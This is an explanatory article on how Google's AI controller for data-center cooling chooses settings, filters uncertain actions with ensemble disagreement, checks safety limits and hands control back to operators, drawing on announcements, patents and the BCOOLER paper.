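# Uncertainty filtering, constraint checks and operator override in Google's AI-controlled data-center cooling

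## Data-center cooling and Google's move from AI advice to AI control

In August 2018 Google and DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company, announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling equipment at several Google data centers. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the site, where local automation carried it out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) called the system the first of its kind.

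An earlier version, from 2016, only made recommendations, and operators vetted each one before anything in the building changed. Under direct AI control nobody approves each choice, so software has to catch bad ones. By Google's account, the system discards low-confidence options, two separate sets of checks compare the chosen option with safety limits, and the plant can return to conventional automation at any moment. These safeguards matter because a data center that loses its cooling can overheat within minutes, and Google's data centers house the servers behind Google Search, Gmail and YouTube.

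### How a water-cooled plant removes heat

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat. In a large water-cooled data center, the heat passes through three loops on its way outdoors. In the first, fans push the servers' hot exhaust air across coils full of chilled water, and the cooled air returns to the server intakes. The second loop carries the water in those coils, which Google's engineers call process water. Once it has warmed up, pumps return it to the cooling plant. The third loop carries condenser water, which picks up the heat at the plant and takes it to cooling towers outside. Inside a tower, the water runs down over a large surface while a fan draws air through it. Some of the water evaporates, and the rest comes out colder.

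The weather determines how heat gets from the chilled water to the condenser water. On a cool, dry day the towers can make water cold enough that a heat exchanger between the two loops is sufficient. Engineers call this free cooling, although the pumps and fans still use power. On a warm or humid day the plant also needs chillers, which are large refrigeration machines whose compressors move heat from colder water to warmer water. Chillers usually use the most power in the plant.

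The choice between the two depends on the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that water can reach by evaporation. It varies with humidity as well as air temperature. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) advises in a design guide that free cooling suits climates where the wet-bulb temperature is below 55°F (13°C) for at least 3,000 hours a year, about a third of the time.

### Setpoints, and why the best ones keep changing

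The equipment in such a plant adjusts its valves and motors automatically to hold target values called setpoints. For example, given a chilled-water setpoint of 45°F, a chiller adjusts its compressor until the water leaving it is at 45°F. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, called conventional control, in which a fixed program of rules chooses the setpoints and decides which machines should run. Engineers write these rules from experience and basic physics.

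An AI controller takes over only that upper level. It proposes an action, which is one complete combination of setpoints and on/off choices for the plant. The machines' own controllers still adjust the equipment to meet the setpoints.

Fixed rules don't work well because the best action for one hour can be wasteful a few hours later. For example, the best number of chillers to run depends on how much cooling the building needs. At a site where Luo and colleagues tested their controller, they compared energy use when the wet-bulb temperature was between 55°F and 60°F. Two chillers used more energy than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a unit explained below), but less when it needed 800 tons. A chiller is inefficient when it is nearly idle and when it carries a heavy load alone.

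The power a cooling-tower fan needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed while using around a quarter of the power. Spreading the load over more towers therefore tends to save energy, even though spreading a light load over more chillers wastes it.

The temperature of the water leaving the towers is even harder to set, because the right direction to move it can reverse. When the towers provide all the cooling, a warmer setpoint saves fan power. Jim Gao, then an engineer on Google's data-center team, tested this at a Google site and reported the results in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*. The saving appeared while only the towers were running and vanished in summer, because the chillers there did not start until the towers had reached full capacity. When chillers are running, colder tower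 water can lower the plant's total power use. The fans use more, but the chillers have less work to do, and Luo and colleagues found cases in which the plant as a whole used less. The best balance depends on load, air temperature, humidity and the number of machines running, and conventional rules handle it only coarsely.

These choices also affect one another. Gao gives the example of changing the target air temperature in front of the servers, which shifts the load on chillers, towers, heat exchangers and pumps, and each machine's efficiency changes nonlinearly. Operators cannot test every combination on a live plant because weather and server load would change long before the trials ended, and the servers need stable conditions in the meantime. Gamble and Gao put the number of potential actions in the billions.

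### Two measures: PUE and kW/ton

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. If the servers and network equipment draw 10 megawatts and the whole building draws 11.2, the PUE is 11.2 ÷ 10 = 1.12. If all the energy went to the computing equipment, the PUE would be 1.0. Engineers call the part above 1.0 the overhead, which includes cooling, electrical losses and other uses. *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, Google's running record of its own figures, now lists an average PUE of 1.09 for the company's large data centers, against an industry average of 1.56.

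PUE needs careful interpretation because it varies with the seasons and depends on what the operator counts. Google's fleet had a PUE of 1.14 in the summer quarter of 2016 and 1.11 in the next quarter. In 2013 Google widened its definition to include substations, water treatment and staff cafeterias, and said it could report 1.06 or less by leaving such things out. Because PUE is a ratio, a building can also improve its score while using more energy in total.

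The second measure, kW/ton, covers only the cooling system. It is the electrical power used per ton of cooling delivered, so lower is better. A ton here is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kilowatts, named for the cooling effect of a ton of ice melting over a day. *HPC Data Center Cooling Design Considerations*, a set of slides from a US Department of Energy computing center, gives measurements from a time when the center's computers were producing about 8.1 megawatts of heat, or roughly 2,300 tons, and the chiller plant was running at 0.75 kW/ton. The plant was therefore drawing about 2,300 × 0.75 = 1,725 kilowatts.

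The chiller plant used 1,725 kilowatts and the computers used 8,100, so the plant alone added 0.21 to that building's PUE. A 10% improvement in kW/ton would have reduced this to 0.19. A large percentage improvement in cooling can therefore be a small change in PUE, and Google has used both kinds of figure in its announcements.

### 2014: a network that predicted PUE

By the early 2010s Google had already made most of the ordinary energy savings in its buildings. Its average PUE fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, then stayed at 1.12 until the end of 2016. Gao saw an opportunity in data that Google already collected but used for little except monitoring. According to *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014), the work began as a "20 percent project", under Google's custom of letting staff spend part of their time outside their official jobs. Joe Kava, who ran Google's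 data centers, announced the result on 28 May 2014.

Gao's model was a neural network, a program that fits a flexible mathematical function to examples. It had five hidden layers of 50 units each. It predicted PUE from 19 inputs, including server load, outdoor temperature and humidity, wind, the numbers of pumps, towers and chillers running, and several setpoints. Gao used 184,435 readings taken five minutes apart, covering close to two years of operation. He trained the network on 70% of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. On the test data, its predictions had a mean absolute error of 0.004 PUE, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

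Kava presented this as 99.6% accuracy, which is correct but flattering. PUE at a well-run site hardly changes, so even a constant guess would come within a few percent. An error of 0.004 at a PUE of 1.10 is about 4% of the overhead of 0.10, which is the only part that better cooling can reduce. Gao also shuffled the readings before dividing them into training and test sets, so that neither set would lean towards older or newer data. Many test readings therefore came from within minutes of a training reading, in nearly identical weather and load. The score is good evidence that the network could interpolate between conditions in its training data, but much weaker evidence that it could predict PUE under new conditions.

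The field results are more informative. The network predicted that raising the tower-water setpoint by 3°F would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google tried the warmer setting for three weeks and compared the readings with those from a year and a half at the old setting, matched for server load and wet-bulb temperature. PUE was about 0.005 lower in the tower-only conditions described above. In another case, electrical work forced the team to reroute about 40% of a site's server traffic for several days. They used model simulations and local expertise to choose a new arrangement of cooling equipment, and PUE was about 0.02 lower than with the previous arrangement.

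In both cases people decided what to do with the prediction, and Gao explained why they had to. The network's error grew when PUE rose above 1.14, because the training data held few such readings. He also noted that quite different internal settings of a network can fit the same data equally well. The safeguard in 2014 was the "reasonable discretion" that he left to the analyst and the operator.

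### 2016: recommendations for operators

DeepMind's researchers joined the work in the first half of 2016. Evans and Gao (2016) announced the outcome on 20 July in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. They gave three reasons why people and formulas have trouble running a data center's cooling plant well. First, the equipment, its settings and the surroundings interact in complicated ways. Second, nobody can write a rule for every situation, so the plant adapts slowly to changes such as the weather. Third, data centers differ enough that a model tuned for one may not work for another.

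Gao had described a single neural network that predicted efficiency. The new system used ensembles, each consisting of several networks trained separately to make the same prediction. One ensemble forecast the average future PUE. Two others forecast the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to simulate the recommended actions and make sure that none would take the plant outside its operating limits. The system already had a form of automatic safety check while people were still carrying out every change.

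Evans and Gao tested the system on one live data center. They reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, equivalent to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead once electrical losses and other non-cooling items are counted, and that the site reached its lowest PUE on record. The two percentages imply that cooling made up a little under 40% of the site's overhead. Evans and Gao did not publish the site's PUE. If it was Google's average of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would have lowered it to about 1.10 and saved around 1.6% of the building's total energy, which is still a lot of power for a company that uses as much electricity as Google.

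The published evidence for the 40% saving is thin. It consists of a graph of one "typical" day, on which PUE drops when the machine-learning recommendations are switched on and jumps back when they are switched off. This is a sensible test design because the building and its equipment stay the same. But Evans and Gao did not state how many days they tested, in which season, or how they allowed for changes in weather and load. They also described the saving as "up to" 40% in one place and as consistently 40% in another. They promised a fuller publication on how they had made the saving.

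### 2018: the handover

Operators learned from the recommendation system. Gamble and Gao mention, for example, that they learned to spread the cooling load across more equipment, as one would expect from the behavior of tower fans. But operators told the developers that implementing the recommendations "required too much operator effort and supervision", and asked whether they could get similar savings without making the changes by hand.

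Their request is understandable. The 2018 system produces a new decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Evans and Gao gave no interval for the 2016 version, but an operator who had to read, judge and enter even a fraction of that number would have had little time for anything else. A slower pace would presumably have given up some of the savings, because weather and load keep changing. However, the complaint is known publicly only from the developers' account. Dan Fuenffinger, the one operator whom Gamble and Gao quote by name, praises the new system and does not discuss the burden of the old one.

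Google announced direct AI control on 17 August 2018, when the system had already been running for most of a year. The performance graph published with the announcement starts in September 2017, and Gamble and Gao describe nine months of improvement since autonomous control launched, with average energy savings reaching about 30%.

Operators defined the AI's safety limits and could leave AI control whenever they chose, but they no longer reviewed each action before it took effect. It is hard to judge how much protection that review had provided, because Google and DeepMind released no count of the recommendations that operators had refused or altered between 2016 and 2018. The more bad recommendations operators had caught, the more the new safeguards had to catch in their place.

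### What the public record consists of

The 2018 announcement is the only main source written specifically about the system Google was running. It is a short post for general readers. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most of them in a single sentence. They give no formulas or thresholds and describe the number of sites only as "multiple". Google published the same text on its own blog the same day, under the title *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), with Amanda Gasparik of Google as an additional author. The two posts count as one source.

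Two patents describe in far more detail how such a controller could score actions, handle uncertainty and pass control back. But a patent covers possible designs, often including several alternatives so that the owner can claim them all. These patents therefore show what the inventors had thought of but don't prove that Google installed any of it.

The paper by Luo and colleagues is the most exact of the three kinds of source, with equations, parameter values and a frank account of what went wrong. It describes another controller, BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google tested with the equipment maker Trane at two commercial facilities. Luo and colleagues, who worked at the three companies and were in a position to know, call its core algorithm "similar" to the one used in Google's data centers. They also say that BCOOLER had to manage several chillers, which brought many more possible actions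 and more constraints, and that demand for cooling changed often in the buildings it served, while demand in a Google data center is fairly steady. They added rules to handle these differences. The paper's formulas are therefore firm evidence about BCOOLER but only a reasonable guess about Google's system, and the guess is safer for the central steps than for particular numbers. Luo and colleagues cite the 2018 blog post as their reference for the data-center system itself.

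The announcement is the best evidence of what Google actually ran, followed by the paper and then the patents, but it gives the least technical detail. The sections below name the source for each detail. None of these sources is independent. Gao was an author of the 2014 white paper and both announcements, and everyone who wrote the 2022 paper worked for a company with a stake in the result.

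## How the controller chooses settings every five minutes

Gamble and Gao only outline the five-minute control cycle. The two patents and the BCOOLER paper show how the steps between the sensor snapshot and the new settings could work.

*Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes how to choose the settings. DeepMind filed this patent (US 10,643,121) in January 2017, six months after announcing the recommendation system, and it covers both advice to an operator and direct control. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022) describes how the settings reach the plant. Google first filed that design in April 2017 and, according to Justia's *Patents by Inventor Jim Gao*, received the patent in November 2023. This later patent incorporates the January 2017 one by reference,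 and its 14 inventors include Dan Fuenffinger, the operator quoted in the 2018 announcement, and Jerry Luo, the first author of the BCOOLER paper.

### The snapshot

The snapshot includes measurements such as temperatures, power use, pump speeds and current setpoints. A controller may use only some of them. Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 176 available measurements because the networks learned more about the effects of the settings with fewer inputs.

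Some readings are always missing, and the software has to fill them in. Evans and colleagues suggest using the average value for that measurement, but this is a poor substitute in an emergency, when the true value is likely to be far from average. BCOOLER used a recent reading from the same sensor, which is safer as long as the gap is short.

### Generating the candidates

The software next builds a list of actions to compare. In an example from Evans and colleagues, one action consists of a cooling-tower setpoint of 68 degrees, a condenser-water pump speed of 500 rpm, 10 cooling units running, and a position for the valve that lets water bypass the towers. Several of these settings are continuous, so the design divides each of those into steps. A valve position between 0.0 and 1.0, for example, has 21 possible values (0.0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on). The list contains every combination of values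 across all the settings.

The list of possible actions grows quickly. At one of BCOOLER's two sites, an action had 12 settings. Seven were continuous, such as water temperatures, and five were whole numbers, such as how many towers to run. The whole-number settings can combine in 432 ways. If each continuous setting is limited to four values, the total is 4⁷ × 432, or about 7 million actions. With eight values each, it is about 900 million.

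Luo and colleagues had about one minute to compute each decision, so they cut the list of candidate actions to about 100,000. Most of the reduction came from building each candidate one setting at a time and checking along the way that it met the action constraints, which are limits on the settings themselves. For example, if a limit forbids running three chillers with a single pump, the software drops that combination as soon as it comes up and never generates the thousands of complete actions that contain it.

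They also chose the values of the continuous settings unevenly, with most close to the current value and a few far from it, so the controller could make fine adjustments but also a large change when one was worthwhile. If more than 100,000 candidates were left, the software kept a random selection of about that size.

It is unclear whether or how Google's own system shortened its list. Seven settings with 21 values each give 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, combinations, consistent with the "billions" of potential actions that Gamble and Gao mention. But they also write that the AI calculates its confidence in each one. Taken literally, this means scoring at least 10,000 times as many candidates as BCOOLER did, every five minutes. It seems more likely that the software scored only some of the possible actions.

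### Predicting what each candidate would do

In the design by Evans and colleagues, the candidate settings first go to a group of constraint models, neural networks that each predict one property of the plant, such as water temperature or pressure, over the next hour. The software removes any candidate predicted to take the plant past a limit. A separate ensemble of perhaps 10 networks then predicts the PUE for each remaining candidate. Each network in the ensemble learns from a different random sample of the site's historical data, so their predictions differ somewhat. This design closely matches the 2016 recommendation system.

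The PUE networks predict efficiency more than 30 minutes ahead, and possibly an hour ahead, because the immediate effect of a change can be misleading. For example, slowing the tower fans saves power at once, but the water then warms up and the chillers may use more power. Evans and colleagues also describe a version that looks a full day ahead and accepts a less efficient hour if the day is more efficient overall. They note that looking ahead matters more when the system makes decisions more often. This makes sense, because the effects of a setting can last long after the next decision has replaced it.

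BCOOLER predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Each network in its ensemble had 25 outputs, one for energy use and 24 for measurements that had to stay within limits. For an action taken at 10:00, the energy output was trained to predict the plant's average power between 10:00 and 10:15. If the water had to stay below a certain temperature, the target was the highest reading in those 15 minutes, because the average could be acceptable even if the temperature briefly exceeded the limit. For a lower limit, the target was the lowest reading.

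A fifteen-minute horizon is long enough to see the effect of changing a pump, because the flow of water responds within about five minutes, but too short to decide how many chillers to run. At the Trane sites, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller had to predict whether the others could provide enough cooling for that long. Luo and colleagues left this decision to rules they wrote from expert knowledge and past data. The short horizon worked partly because the networks no longer had to make this decision, which was the slowest. Gamble and Gao do not give the horizon of the 2018 system.

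The software removes the unsafe candidates, then picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use or PUE, usually after adjusting for disagreement among the ensemble's models.

### Why the controller searches through actions

A simpler design would train a policy network, which takes in the sensor readings and outputs the settings directly. It needs no list of candidates and produces the settings almost immediately.

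Luo and colleagues decided against a network that outputs settings directly, mainly because of the constraints. BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting conditions, and it is difficult to build a network whose output satisfies all of them. Developers can penalize violations during training, but then somebody has to decide how much saved energy would justify water that is one degree too warm. Luo and colleagues found such numbers very hard to get.

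A search avoids the problem because the software can delete every candidate that breaks a limit, however well the networks predict it would perform. The software can therefore enforce limits on the settings exactly, and an operator can tighten one without anyone retraining a network. It enforces limits on future temperatures and pressures less reliably, because it can delete only the candidates that it predicts will violate them. The same applies to the design by Evans and colleagues.

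Searching has drawbacks too. The controller can miss a better setting that lies between the values on its list. A large search also tends to select candidates whose predictions are too low, because that error makes them look better than they are. The lowest of 100,000 predictions is therefore more likely than most to be an underestimate, so a controller that searches especially needs a way to detect unreliable predictions.

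### From the cloud to the plant and back

In the system Gao and colleagues describe, the cloud software sends its chosen settings through a proxy, which passes them to the local control system using an industrial communication protocol such as Modbus. The software can also send a heartbeat, a signal that shows the connection is still working. The local control system checks whether the settings are safe to adopt. If they are, it applies them and sends fresh sensor data back to the cloud for the next decision. If they are not, the plant switches to conventional control.

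The result of each decision also becomes training data. In the design by Evans and colleagues, the software records the state of the plant, the settings it chose and the resulting efficiency. It retrains the networks when their performance gets worse or it has collected enough new records. Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER's networks every day, so a decision could affect the controller's behavior the next day. The data still built up slowly, at around 10,000 examples a month.

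Google's figures are far larger and hard to interpret. A graph in the 2018 announcement shows the number of training examples growing from roughly 12 million to over 80 million in about ten months. One plant with a snapshot every five minutes would add fewer than 90,000 in that time, so growth on that scale would require nearly 800 such plants. Presumably the graph counts something other than snapshots, such as separate records for each machine, but Gamble and Gao do not define "training examples".

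### Reinforcement learning or predictive control?

Published accounts disagree about whether the controller uses reinforcement learning or model predictive control. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward over time. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the plant to forecast the results of a planned series of actions, carries out the first action, then takes new measurements and plans again. Both kinds of controller can read sensors, make predictions and issue new settings every five minutes, so Google's published outline could describe either.

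Luo and colleagues had good reasons to call BCOOLER reinforcement learning. Its reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. The networks learned from experience how much energy use tended to follow each action, the controller used those estimates to choose better actions, and the next day's training included the results. This alternation is a standard reinforcement learning method called policy iteration. Luo and colleagues also describe the core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers, implying that Google's system was reinforcement learning too.

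Other sources have applied the label "reinforcement learning" directly to Google's system. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper that shares several authors with the BCOOLER paper, gives the 40% cut in Google's cooling energy as an example of reinforcement learning in use. MIT Technology Review's 2018 report on that year's launch, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, said that the algorithm learned by trial and error and compared it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* described it similarly.

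Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, is more cautious. He counts BCOOLER among real-world uses of reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's data centers. He would want a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Yet the same passage says BCOOLER builds on "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling", which is not entirely consistent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) puts the 2016 system in neither category and calls it "neural network recommendations". It lists a different project at Google's data centers, which Lazic and colleagues reported in 2018, under predictive control. Rawat's question is reasonable because Google has used predictive control for cooling at least once.

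The primary sources do not settle whether the controller uses reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term. Evans and colleagues mention supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded outcomes, but also a "reinforcement learning loop" with a delayed reward. Gao and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as one way to train the network. The example from Chervonyi and colleagues is weak evidence for reinforcement learning because the 40% figure comes from the 2016 system, which Evans and Gao described simply as networks trained to predict PUE, temperature and pressure.

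Luo and colleagues also argue that predictive control needs a detailed physical model of every building, which their method avoids. But engineers can also fit the model for predictive control to data, and such a model is similar to a network that predicts the next 15 minutes from the plant's state and settings. The best evidence about the 2018 system is still the statement by Luo and colleagues that it resembled BCOOLER. If so, "reinforcement learning" is a reasonable name for it, although the name makes the system sound more experimental than anything Google has described.

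Whether the controller is called reinforcement learning matters for safety mainly because reinforcement learning systems often explore, meaning they try actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. BCOOLER deliberately explored in a small share of its decisions. Gamble and Gao do not mention whether Google's system explored in live data centers.

### Where the eight safeguards act

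Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but do not say where each one fits in the cycle. The table below lists them in the rough order they would apply, using the patents as a guide where the announcement gives no timing.

| Safeguard | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the AI has low confidence | In the cloud, while the AI is choosing |
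| Two-layer verification | Compares the chosen action with two separate sets of limits | In the cloud, then at the site before execution |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact | Throughout the cycle |
| Continuous monitoring | Looks for violations of the safety limits | Throughout the cycle |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant into a neutral state | After AI control violates a limit |
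| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes to the equipment | During a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant in place of the AI | After AI control ends |
| Human override | Lets an operator overrule the AI | At any time |

The announcement describes the cloud layer of verification in two ways. In one passage, the AI looks for the lowest energy use among actions that satisfy the safety constraints. In another, the AI finds the best action first, and the software then checks it against the operators' list of constraints. Google may have done both, or the two passages may describe the same step.

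Only uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification are designed to stop a bad action before it reaches the equipment. If a harmful action passes both, the next decision may be almost five minutes away. That could be too long for a plant losing its cooling, so monitoring and failover have to work faster than the control cycle. Gamble and Gao call the monitoring "continuous" but do not give its speed.

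According to *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, a data center manager could see how confident the algorithm was in its proposed changes and could step in if it seemed to be doing something wrong.

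## How uncertainty changes which action is chosen

Gamble and Gao write that the AI "calculates its confidence that this is a good action" for every potential action, and that the uncertainty filter eliminates those with low confidence. They say the purpose is to make sure that "we only implement high confidence actions". They published no formula for confidence, no rejection threshold, and no figure for how many actions the filter rejects.

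"Good" is also ambiguous here, because an action can be bad by letting the cooling water get too warm or, much less seriously, by wasting electricity. A controller can predict one reliably and the other poorly. The BCOOLER paper, which gives the only complete set of formulas, treats uncertainty about safety limits quite differently from uncertainty about energy.

### How an ensemble estimates uncertainty

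A single neural network gives the same kind of prediction whether its training data contained thousands of similar situations or none. If it predicts that an action will use 500 kilowatts, that number doesn't show how far off the prediction might be.

An ensemble gives some indication of how uncertain a prediction is, because its networks make similar predictions where plentiful training data constrain them and more varied predictions where the data are sparse. The software uses the mean of the predictions as its forecast and their standard deviation, called the ensemble disagreement, as its measure of uncertainty.

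This only works if the networks differ from one another. In the design by Evans and colleagues, the 10 or so networks differ because each learns from its own random sample of the data. The software puts each reading back before drawing the next, so some readings appear several times in a sample and others not at all. If each sample is as large as the original dataset, it contains about 63% of the original readings. Under the patent, the networks can also have different architectures.

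Luo and colleagues also used 10 networks, but all had the same architecture and training data. Each started from different random weights and received the data in a different order. Training changes the weights in small steps, so networks that start with different weights usually end up somewhat different. An ensemble also multiplies the computation, and with 100,000 candidate actions, BCOOLER needed about a million network evaluations for each decision.

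Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how well an ensemble measures what the data leave unknown when its networks differ only in their random seeds. For several classification tasks, they made randomly reweighted copies of a training set and trained a whole ensemble on each copy to separate the variation caused by the data from the variation caused by the seeds. The seeds caused most of the variation, and an ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset captured that part. BCOOLER may therefore have lost little by not resampling its data, although its networks predicted quantities such as power and temperature, not classes.

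*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the size of the disagreement among models trained from random starts can depend on technical choices, such as the scale of the initial weights, rather than on how much the data leave unknown. If so, a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts might correspond to a typical error of 5 kilowatts or of 50.

The accuracy of the ensemble's standard deviation matters more for safety limits than for comparing the energy use of different actions. Comparing actions mostly requires that less familiar ones have larger standard deviations, and engineers can adjust the weight given to the disagreement if it is too small or too large overall. A safety limit is a fixed temperature, so if the ensemble understates its temperature errors by half, the safety margin is half as wide as intended. Engineers won't know to widen it unless they compare the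 predictions with measured temperatures. Luo and colleagues do not report such a comparison for the ensemble's standard deviation.

Even a well-behaved ensemble measures only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's ignorance and which more data can reduce. It does not measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the process itself. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain this usual distinction in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, where they rate ensembles of this type as the "gold standard" among current methods. Demand for cooling might jump ten minutes after a decision, for example, for reasons that no sensor could have shown in advance. Ten networks trained on plenty of data could then agree closely on the average result of an action even though the actual results vary widely.

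BCOOLER's networks were trained to minimize squared error and gave one value for each quantity, so their outputs did not include an estimate of this kind of noise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns against treating the spread of such an ensemble's predictions as its total uncertainty or as a calibrated error interval. The spread can also be small when all the networks are wrong.

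### The formulas in BCOOLER

BCOOLER's algorithm uses the standard deviation of its ensemble's predictions to filter actions, to choose among those that remain, and occasionally to explore. In the formulas below, μ is the mean of the predictions and σ is their standard deviation. The subscript E marks energy use, and c marks a quantity with a safety limit, such as a water temperature. α sets how much weight σ gets.

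The safety filter comes first. If u is the upper limit for the constrained quantity, an action survives only if

μ_c + α × σ_c ≤ u

Luo and colleagues set α to 1, so the predicted temperature must be at least one standard deviation below the limit. For a lower limit, such as a minimum water flow, the prediction must be at least that far above it. The software applies this test for each of the 24 observation constraints and rejects any action that fails even one.

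In 95% of decisions, the controller then chooses the surviving action with the highest value of

−μ_E − α × σ_E

When α, the weight on disagreement between predictions, is 1, the system chooses the action with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and disagreement, so a kilowatt of disagreement counts against an action as much as a kilowatt of predicted use.

The other 5% of decisions are for exploration, and the sign of the disagreement changes:

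score = −μ_E + α × σ_E

An action's score now includes a bonus for uncertainty. The controller draws an action at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score), so every surviving action has some chance and those with higher scores have more. β controls how strongly the score affects the choice, and Luo and colleagues set it to 0.01.

The same α appears in all three formulas, so raising it widens the safety margins and makes normal decisions more conservative, but also makes exploratory decisions favor uncertain actions more strongly.

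The patent by Evans and colleagues, filed more than five years before the BCOOLER paper appeared, describes a matching pair of rankings for energy. A "pessimistic" ranking adds a constant times the standard deviation to the mean predicted PUE, and an "optimistic" one subtracts it. Since a lower PUE is better, the pessimistic ranking penalizes disagreement and the optimistic one rewards it. Evans and colleagues do not give values for the constants or say how often the controller should use each ranking. They also describe a simpler option, choosing the action with the lowest mean and ignoring the disagreement.

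The sources on Google's own system are less specific about safety limits and do not describe adding the standard deviation to the constraint models' predictions. A safety margin for uncertainty is therefore well documented for BCOOLER, but for Google's system it can only be inferred from the statement that the core algorithms are similar.

In the later patent by Gao and colleagues, the local control system can reject the AI's proposed settings as unstable if their variance over recent decisions is too high. This test differs from measuring disagreement among the networks, since ten networks could agree perfectly at every step while the settings swung back and forth.

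### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a plant must keep its chilled water at or below 45°F. Three candidate actions remain after the controller checks the limits on the settings themselves. The figure after each ± sign is the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, and α is 1.

| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature plus one standard deviation (°F) | Normal score | Exploration score |
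|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 | 43.5 ± 0.5 | 44.0 | −510 | −490 |
| B | 470 ± 60 | 43.8 ± 0.6 | 44.4 | −530 | −410 |
| C | 450 ± 15 | 44.6 ± 0.8 | 45.4 | removed | removed |

Action C has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is within the limit. The safety filter still removes it because adding the uncertainty to that temperature gives 44.6 + 0.8 = 45.4°F, which is over the limit. B has lower predicted power than A, but the networks' predictions for B vary much more. After subtracting the uncertainty penalty, B's normal score is −470 − 60 = −530 and A's is −500 − 10 = −510, so the controller chooses A.

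In an exploratory decision, B scores −470 + 60 = −410 and A scores −500 + 10 = −490. The difference of 80, multiplied by 0.01, gives 0.8, so the controller is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely to pick B as A. It would pick B about 69% of the time and A about 31%. It still cannot pick C, because the safety filter removes C before the controller decides whether to explore.

The choice between A and B depends on α. With α at 0, the controller would ignore the disagreement and pick B, which has the lower mean. The two actions tie when α is 0.6, and the controller would pick A at any higher value. Luo and colleagues do not explain why they chose 1, and they ran no live comparison with other values. More generally, they say they could not compare versions of the controller during the experiments, because each would have had to run for a long time to cover a fair range of weather and load.

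If the real errors in the temperature predictions follow a bell curve with the ensemble's standard deviation, which is an optimistic assumption, the chance of exceeding 45°F would be about 0.1% for A, 2% for B and 31% for C. An action that only just passes the filter, with a prediction one standard deviation below the limit, would have a chance of about 16%. An α of 2 would reduce that to about 2%.

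A margin of one standard deviation is fairly modest protection for a limit that must never be broken. It is more reasonable for BCOOLER, because Luo and colleagues say that small violations of the observation constraints were acceptable at their sites, and they also had other safeguards. How much margin a data center needs depends partly on where operators set the limit, which may already be well below the temperature at which anything goes wrong.

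Rejecting uncertain actions can also waste energy. The controller predicted that C would use 50 kilowatts less than A, a saving of 10%. If the water would have peaked at 44.6°F under C, the filter lost that saving without preventing a violation. Better predictions could recover the saving without changing the limit. For example, C would just pass if the standard deviation of its predicted temperature fell from 0.8°F to 0.4°F.

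### Removing an action or marking it down

BCOOLER removes any action that fails its safety filter, however much energy the action is predicted to save. It would still remove C if C's predicted power fell to 300 kilowatts. Uncertainty about energy only worsens an action's score, and a large enough predicted saving can make up for that. B would beat A if B's predicted power were below 450 kilowatts, even though the networks' predictions would differ six times as much for B as for A.

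It makes sense to treat uncertainty about energy use differently from uncertainty about temperature. If the controller is wrong about energy use, the plant wastes some electricity until a later decision corrects the mistake, but an error about temperature can harm the servers. Removing every action with uncertain energy use would also discard many safe ones.

The energy penalty probably improves safety somewhat, though indirectly. Luo and colleagues explain it as a way to keep the controller close to situations that its training data cover well, where the networks' predictions should differ less. An action with an unfamiliar effect on power often has an unfamiliar effect on temperature too. A large search also tends to select actions whose energy use the networks have underestimated, and the penalty can counteract this if the networks' predictions for those actions differ.

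The penalty changes which action is chosen only when some actions are more uncertain than others, which limits its effect in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose an unusual heat wave leaves the networks with little relevant data, and every remaining action has an energy standard deviation of 60 kilowatts. The controller subtracts 60 from every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It then picks the action with the lowest mean prediction, however high the uncertainty is.

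If the software instead used an absolute cutoff, rejecting every action with a standard deviation above 50 kilowatts, it would remove B in the example and every action in the heat wave. The AI would then have nothing to propose, and the site's conventional rules would have to take over. This would be safer in one sense, but a cutoff set too low could switch the AI off whenever the weather was unusual.

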